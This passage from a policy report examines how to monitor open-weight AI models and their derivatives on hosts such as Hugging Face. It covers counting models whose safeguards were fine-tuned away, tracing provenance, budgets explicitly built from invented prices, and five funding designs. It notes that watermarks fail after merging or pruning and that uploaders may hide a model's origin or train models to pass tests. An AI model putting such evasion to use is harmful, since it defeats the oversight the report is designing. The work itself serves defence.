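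Nvidia also has reasons to be cautious about enforcement. It sells the chips that run these models, so it benefits when people download and use more models. It also develops the Nemotron models, which compete with others on the platform, so a rival might suspect unfair treatment if Hugging Face removed its model. Independent reviewers and published reasons for each removal would reduce that concern. Outsiders could judge whether enforcement had changed if they had regular figures, starting from before the sale, on how many models Hugging Face tested and removed.

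### Counting models without safeguards

Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned "thousands" of text models to disable safeguards, but they give no exact number or date. This rough count is enough to show that such models are easy to find, but not whether their number is growing or how many people use them.

A precise count requires a definition of a separate model. Suppose a search for labels such as "uncensored" finds 5,000 files on a host, but 3,000 of them are compressed copies of the other 2,000. People have then removed safeguards only 2,000 times. Some labels will also be wrong, because an uploader may claim to have removed refusals that are still there. The search will also miss models like Willow, whose pages don't carry such labels. Testing a random sample of labelled and unlabelled files with a short set of harmful requests would give an estimate of both errors.

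Tracing derivatives by technical means is harder. One method compares models' weights to infer which model came from which, and Tse and colleagues describe a proposal for a searchable atlas of public models. Another hides an identifying mark, or watermark, in the weights. But Casper and colleagues cite evidence that watermarks designed to identify a model's output can become undetectable after someone quantizes, fine-tunes, merges or prunes the model, the usual ways to make a derivative.

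Image models show why these counts matter. Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation and others, report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also list six families of image and video models often used for deepfakes, of which only FLUX and Wan document any data curation for safety. A child-protection body that finds an illegal image can try to have it removed, but may not be able to tell from the image which model produced it. Someone who monitored the models could report them directly to their hosts.

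### What has an observer and what does not

| Part of the ecosystem | Paid, recurring observer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Leading new open-weight models | AISI, CAISI and Concordia AI | No stated plan to retest older models |
| Malicious code in files on Hugging Face | Security firms | Does not test behaviour |
| Large developers' safety policies | Future of Life Institute | Depends heavily on what companies disclose |
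| Behaviour of models from less prominent developers, such as Larch | None identified | |
| Behaviour of derivatives | None identified | |
| Number and origin of models without safeguards | None identified | |

"None identified" means only that the organizations in the first table do not publicly offer these services, so the hospital could not rely on them for information about Larch-Clinic. Such observers may still exist. Hugging Face may test some uploads without announcing it, a security firm or intelligence agency might track modified models privately, and university groups may have counted the models on a host more than once.

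Legal duties do not clearly fill the gap. According to Tse and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models treats someone who modifies a model as its "provider" once the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Training Larch on clinical letters might not meet that test, although other rules, such as those on medical devices, could still apply to Larch-Clinic. The maker of Willow is anonymous, so a regulator might not know whom to contact. Tse and colleagues say it is unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

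Asking the hosts would be the quickest way to find out whether the gaps are real. A host could say how many derivatives it tested for behaviour in the past year, how often it repeated the tests, who paid for them and how many models it removed as a result of the testing.

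## Proposals for a funded monitor and what each would cost

If hosts do not already test how derivative models behave, someone else would have to, and the work would be much the same whoever paid for it. A monitor has to find new models, trace their parents, choose which ones to test, test them, report the results and repeat the process. At invented but plausible prices, this would cost between $1.8 million and $2.8 million a year for a host the size of Hugging Face, mostly in salaries. Many governments and technology companies could afford that, but they may find it harder to agree on who should run the monitor, what it should publish and whether anyone must act on its warnings.

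### Finding models and tracing their parents

Finding new models is the easiest step, because the host lists them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, posted in August 2025, covered 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted more than 2.6 million on 28 February 2026. If the two teams collected their data seven to twelve months apart, the host gained roughly 2,000 to 3,500 models a day, not counting any that uploaders deleted in between. Casper and colleagues' figure of potentially thousands a day looks about right. The host's cooperation still helps, because Hugging Face capped each list of models at 1,000 entries. The first team consulted Hugging Face staff while collecting its data.

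Tracing a model's parent is much harder. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Documentation may also be wrong. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one piece of critical information missing or incorrect.

Checking every pair among 2.6 million models would take about 3.4 trillion comparisons, so a monitor has to narrow the search. *Witness Overlap* (2026) divides the task into two stages, first finding the family a model belongs to and then working out which members descend from which. A monitor that compared 2,000 new uploads a day with technical fingerprints of 500 well-known original models would make a million comparisons daily. Casper and colleagues consider that testing whether two models are independent takes little computation. Only uploads that matched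 a family would go on to the second stage.

Speed is not the only obstacle. Casper and colleagues list four others:

- merged models;
- models trained to imitate a model with a different design;
- measuring how much each parent contributed;
- uploaders who deliberately hide a model's origin.

There has since been some progress on merged models. The *modelDNA* tool estimates the proportions of a merged model from small samples of its weights, and its developers checked the estimates against merges with public recipes. The tool might be able to link the invented model Willow to Larch-Free and Larch-Clinic, but success on those merges does not show that it would work when someone is trying to conceal one.

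The tool's developers consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, so they designed it to give no answer when the evidence is weak. At 2,000 uploads a day, a 1% false-match rate would wrongly link 20 models a day to someone else's work. People would have to check each match before the monitor acted on it.

### Choosing what to test

Most uploads probably have few users. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) found that most models on Hugging Face had no links to public applications there, and that the top 10% of linked models accounted for 79.8% of the links. A monitor could therefore cover much of the visible use by testing a small share of models. However, a new upload has no record of use, and a model like Larch-Clinic could affect thousands of patients without appearing in any public application.

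A monitor can get earlier clues from the parent model and the uploader. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the research firm 10a Labs, identified 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed, uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, 52% of which came from three accounts. This count is more precise than the "thousands" that Casper and colleagues reported, but it comes from a single study rather than a continuing service. The study relied mainly on keyword searches, and about 30% of the results were false positives.

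A random sample would help catch the unlabelled models that such searches miss. According to 10a Labs, uploads of models without safeguards peaked at 879 to 1,077 a month in early 2026. At 2,000 uploads a day, the higher figure is about 1.8% of all uploads. At that rate, testing 20 random uploads a day would find around 130 such models a year, enough to notice if their share doubled. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models adapted for harmful services, likewise tested a sample from each category because testing every model would have cost too much.

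### A worked budget

Suppose 2,000 models arrive each day, the monitor tests 5% of them, and each test takes two accelerator-hours at $2.50 an hour. All the assumptions in this budget are invented. Testing 100 models a day would cost $500, or $182,500 a year. Eight staff at $200,000 each would cost another $1.6 million, so computing would make up about 10% of the total.

The computing price may be a little low. The UK government has set aside 160,000 GPU-hours for people building open-source AI tools for public services, according to ITPro's *The UK is betting big on the power of open source AI*. Those hours are worth more than £500,000, or just over £3 each. The monitor would use 73,000 hours a year, so an allocation of that size would last more than two years.

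The yearly computing bill depends on the share of uploads tested and the length of each test:

| Share tested | Half an accelerator-hour each | 2 accelerator-hours each | 20 accelerator-hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $9,125 | $36,500 | $365,000 |
| 5% | $45,625 | $182,500 | $1.8 million |
| 20% | $182,500 | $730,000 | $7.3 million |
| 100% | $912,500 | $3.65 million | $36.5 million |

Two accelerator-hours might be enough for a short test of a model like Larch. Testing a trillion-parameter model on 27 accelerators for two hours would take 54 accelerator-hours and cost $135, which is still affordable if the monitor tests only a few models that large.

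The cost depends most on how much time staff spend reviewing results. Suppose one tested model in ten needs two hours of human review. If each employee works 1,600 hours a year, an hour costs $125, so review costs an average of $25 per tested model, compared with $5 for computing. Reviewing would occupy between four and five of the eight staff. Testing 20% of uploads instead of 5% would require about 18 reviewers, and would increase spending on salaries by $2.7 million and on computing by about $550,000. Computing would cost more than review only if the average test took over ten accelerator-hours.

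A monitor would probably need some human review. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used four annotators to collect facts that could not be gathered automatically, including whether one model was derived from another. A monitor that relied on a single AI judge might also accuse the wrong uploader or miss a dangerous model.

The budget so far covers testing each selected model once. Retesting the 1,000 most-used models every month would add $60,000 for computing and $300,000 for review. Adding 30% for storage, legal advice and offices would bring the total to about $2.8 million a year. The $12.5 million that AI companies gave for open-source software security in March 2026 would fund the monitor for about four and a half years.

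### Reporting the results

A public list of models that fail safety tests could help people find the most dangerous ones. The added risk would be small for models openly labelled as lacking safeguards, since anyone can already search for them. It would be greater if the list exposed an unlabelled model such as Willow, or ranked models by how much they could help an attacker. The monitor could publish totals and trends but share the sensitive names only with hosts and the original developers. Independent reviewers could recheck a confidential sample, because secrecy would otherwise make mistakes hard to detect.

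Accidental faults should be disclosed more openly. If Larch-Clinic invents doses, hospitals need to know which model to stop using, and a public warning gives criminals little help.

Monitoring could also turn into surveillance of lawful users. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects that used or recommended models without safeguards. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Safety researchers also remove a model's refusals so they can measure what it can do. A monitor can test public files without collecting download records or identifying users, and its rules could forbid both.

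This objection applies more strongly to the identity checks that Tse and colleagues expect hosts to take over. A host that had to identify everyone who downloaded Larch would collect information on many researchers and hobbyists to find a few criminals, who could get the model elsewhere.

Hosts can respond quickly when a report shows a clear violation. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes how researchers reported malicious model files to Hugging Face, which removed one within two days. A medical model that sometimes gives the wrong dose is a harder case than malware, because it may not break any of the host's rules.

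Removal also leaves other copies in place. 10a Labs found that other users had repackaged each original model an average of 2.4 times, and that copies survived under other accounts and on other hosts. *Monet* describes a large-scale move of harmful image models to an archive site after their original host changed its policy. A monitor could track public copies across sites, but not copies on private disks. Its counts would therefore be minimums, and a fall in public uploads might only mean that people were sharing files privately instead.

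### Five ways to run a monitor

Casper and colleagues call for infrastructure to test models at scale but do not say who should pay for it. Tse and colleagues propose a framework, also without a budget, that would reserve the most intensive effort, including continuous monitoring after release, for models more capable than the best closed ones. This would direct money towards the most dangerous models but might leave Larch-Clinic with no outside tester.

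After a meeting in Singapore, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped write the 2026 consensus on AI safety research. They made tracing harmful open-weight models a research priority, but warned that determined people can get around most monitoring methods. They did not include a plan for an institution.

The table combines published proposals with designs based on existing organizations. The costs come from the invented budget.

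| Design | Proposal or model | Payer and yearly cost | Independence | Access | Legal power | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Expansion of the UK and US institutes | Taxpayers, $2.8m | Independent of developers but not of ministers | Public files; more by agreement | Whatever lawmakers grant | Political priorities change |
| Industry foundation | Similar to OpenSSF | Seven companies, about $400,000 each | Weak unless funding is guaranteed | Good if hosts join | None | Goes easy on its funders |
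| University consortium | Extension of academic studies of Hugging Face | Grants, about $2.4m | Strong, apart from pressure to win grants | Public files, with hosts' help | None | Stops when grants or theses end |
| Duty or fee | Host duties in *Monet* and Tse and colleagues; the fee is hypothetical | Hosts or large developers, $2.8m | Depends on who runs the tests | Best, since hosts receive the uploads | Strong | Uploaders move to other hosts |
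| Incident-sharing centre | Tse and colleagues and the Singapore consensus | Members, about $800,000 | Depends on its members | Only what members report | None if reporting is voluntary | Members keep quiet |

**A government institute** could start easily because it doesn't need a developer's permission to download open weights. In August 2026 White House officials told US companies that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from the administration's new testing programme, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CAISI, the US institute, could still test these models on its own initiative, as it had already done, but the exemption shows that a government can leave open-weight models out of its main programme even while it worries about them. An institute's leadership can also be unstable. CAISI's head resigned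 in July after three months, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

Transformer also describes a bill, the Frontier Act, that would let the US government suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could use that power to stop a planned release, but not to recall a model already released. Larch-Clinic's medical errors would also fall far below the bill's threshold.

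**An industry foundation** could raise the money fastest. Its main weakness is capture, because staff who depend on a few large developers for next year's budget have a reason to test other developers' models more harshly. The foundation could copy the Gujarat pollution audits, which assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. Its members could pay for five years in advance, have some of the models chosen by lottery, and give up the right to block publication.

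Universities would be more willing to criticize large developers, and they have experience mapping Hugging Face. Replacing four of the eight staff with eight doctoral students at $60,000 each would save about $400,000 a year, including overheads. But the students would need to publish and would leave after a few years, so a consortium would also need permanent posts where running the same tests well counted towards promotion.

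**A legal duty or a fee** would stop companies from leaving others to pay. *Monet* recommends that hosts screen datasets, document where they came from and control access to sensitive ones. Lawmakers could also require behavioural tests of popular models. Hosts could charge uploaders about $3.80 per model, but even this small fee might drive hobbyists to other hosts. Charging ten large developers $280,000 each would avoid this. Developers could reasonably object to paying for scrutiny of derivatives they did not make, but their releases create some of the work, and they benefit when others find and publicize flaws in their models.

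Lawmakers could also offer AI companies antitrust protection in return for contributing to monitoring. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes protecting companies from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security, if they regularly release open-weight models that have passed independent risk evaluations. Those evaluations would take place before release, so lawmakers would have to add a requirement to contribute to monitoring afterwards. Any such law would affect a well-organized industry. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the Business Software Alliance was lobbying for continued access to the models. A modest fee would not end that access, but companies might argue that it was a first step towards restricting it.

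**An incident-sharing centre** would be the cheapest design, since three staff could collect and circulate reports without routinely testing models. The Singapore consensus compares shared incident reporting to competing aircraft manufacturers pooling accident data. But AI misuse is less obvious than a plane crash, and the centre would learn about a scam written with Larch-Free only if someone traced it to the model. The centre would be more useful alongside a monitor that tested models, because each could investigate leads from the other.

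### What a philanthropy could fund

A large donation could support a government institute's outside partners, a foundation or a university consortium. One precedent is Canary, a joint project of RAND, a research organization, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI systems can do autonomously. According to RAND's *Canary*, the project has a "major philanthropic commitment" from the Audacious Project, a funding programme at the conference organization TED. RAND adds some of its own discretionary money.

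Canary develops ways to evaluate advanced models before their release, when a developer can still prevent some dangers. Testing at that stage would not find Larch-Free, which someone made by changing the released model, but Canary's methods could still be useful for testing derivatives. Canary's funding suggests that philanthropists will pay for AI evaluation on a large scale, so a monitor's founders would mainly have to persuade them to fund testing after release too.

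### Whether automation would make a standing body unnecessary

Better automated tests could make most of the staff redundant. If only one tested model in a hundred needed human review, instead of one in ten, the yearly cost of reviewing new models would fall from about $910,000 to $91,000. A host could then test models as they arrived, much as it now scans files for malware, and there would be little reason to pay a separate organization to repeat that work.

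Someone would still have to update the tests, settle disputes and check whether uploaders had trained their models to pass. Two or three people at a university or an existing institute might be enough. But automation might not work on this scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes technical methods for reducing the risks of open-weight models as immature and says monitoring misuse remains difficult.

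Funders could pay for a two-year pilot instead of committing to a permanent body. On the full budget, the pilot would cost about $5.6 million. It should record how many alarms needed human review, how long each review took and how often a host or developer acted on the result. Those figures would replace the most important guesses in the budget and show whether funders should next pay for more reviewers, pay for better software or end the funding.
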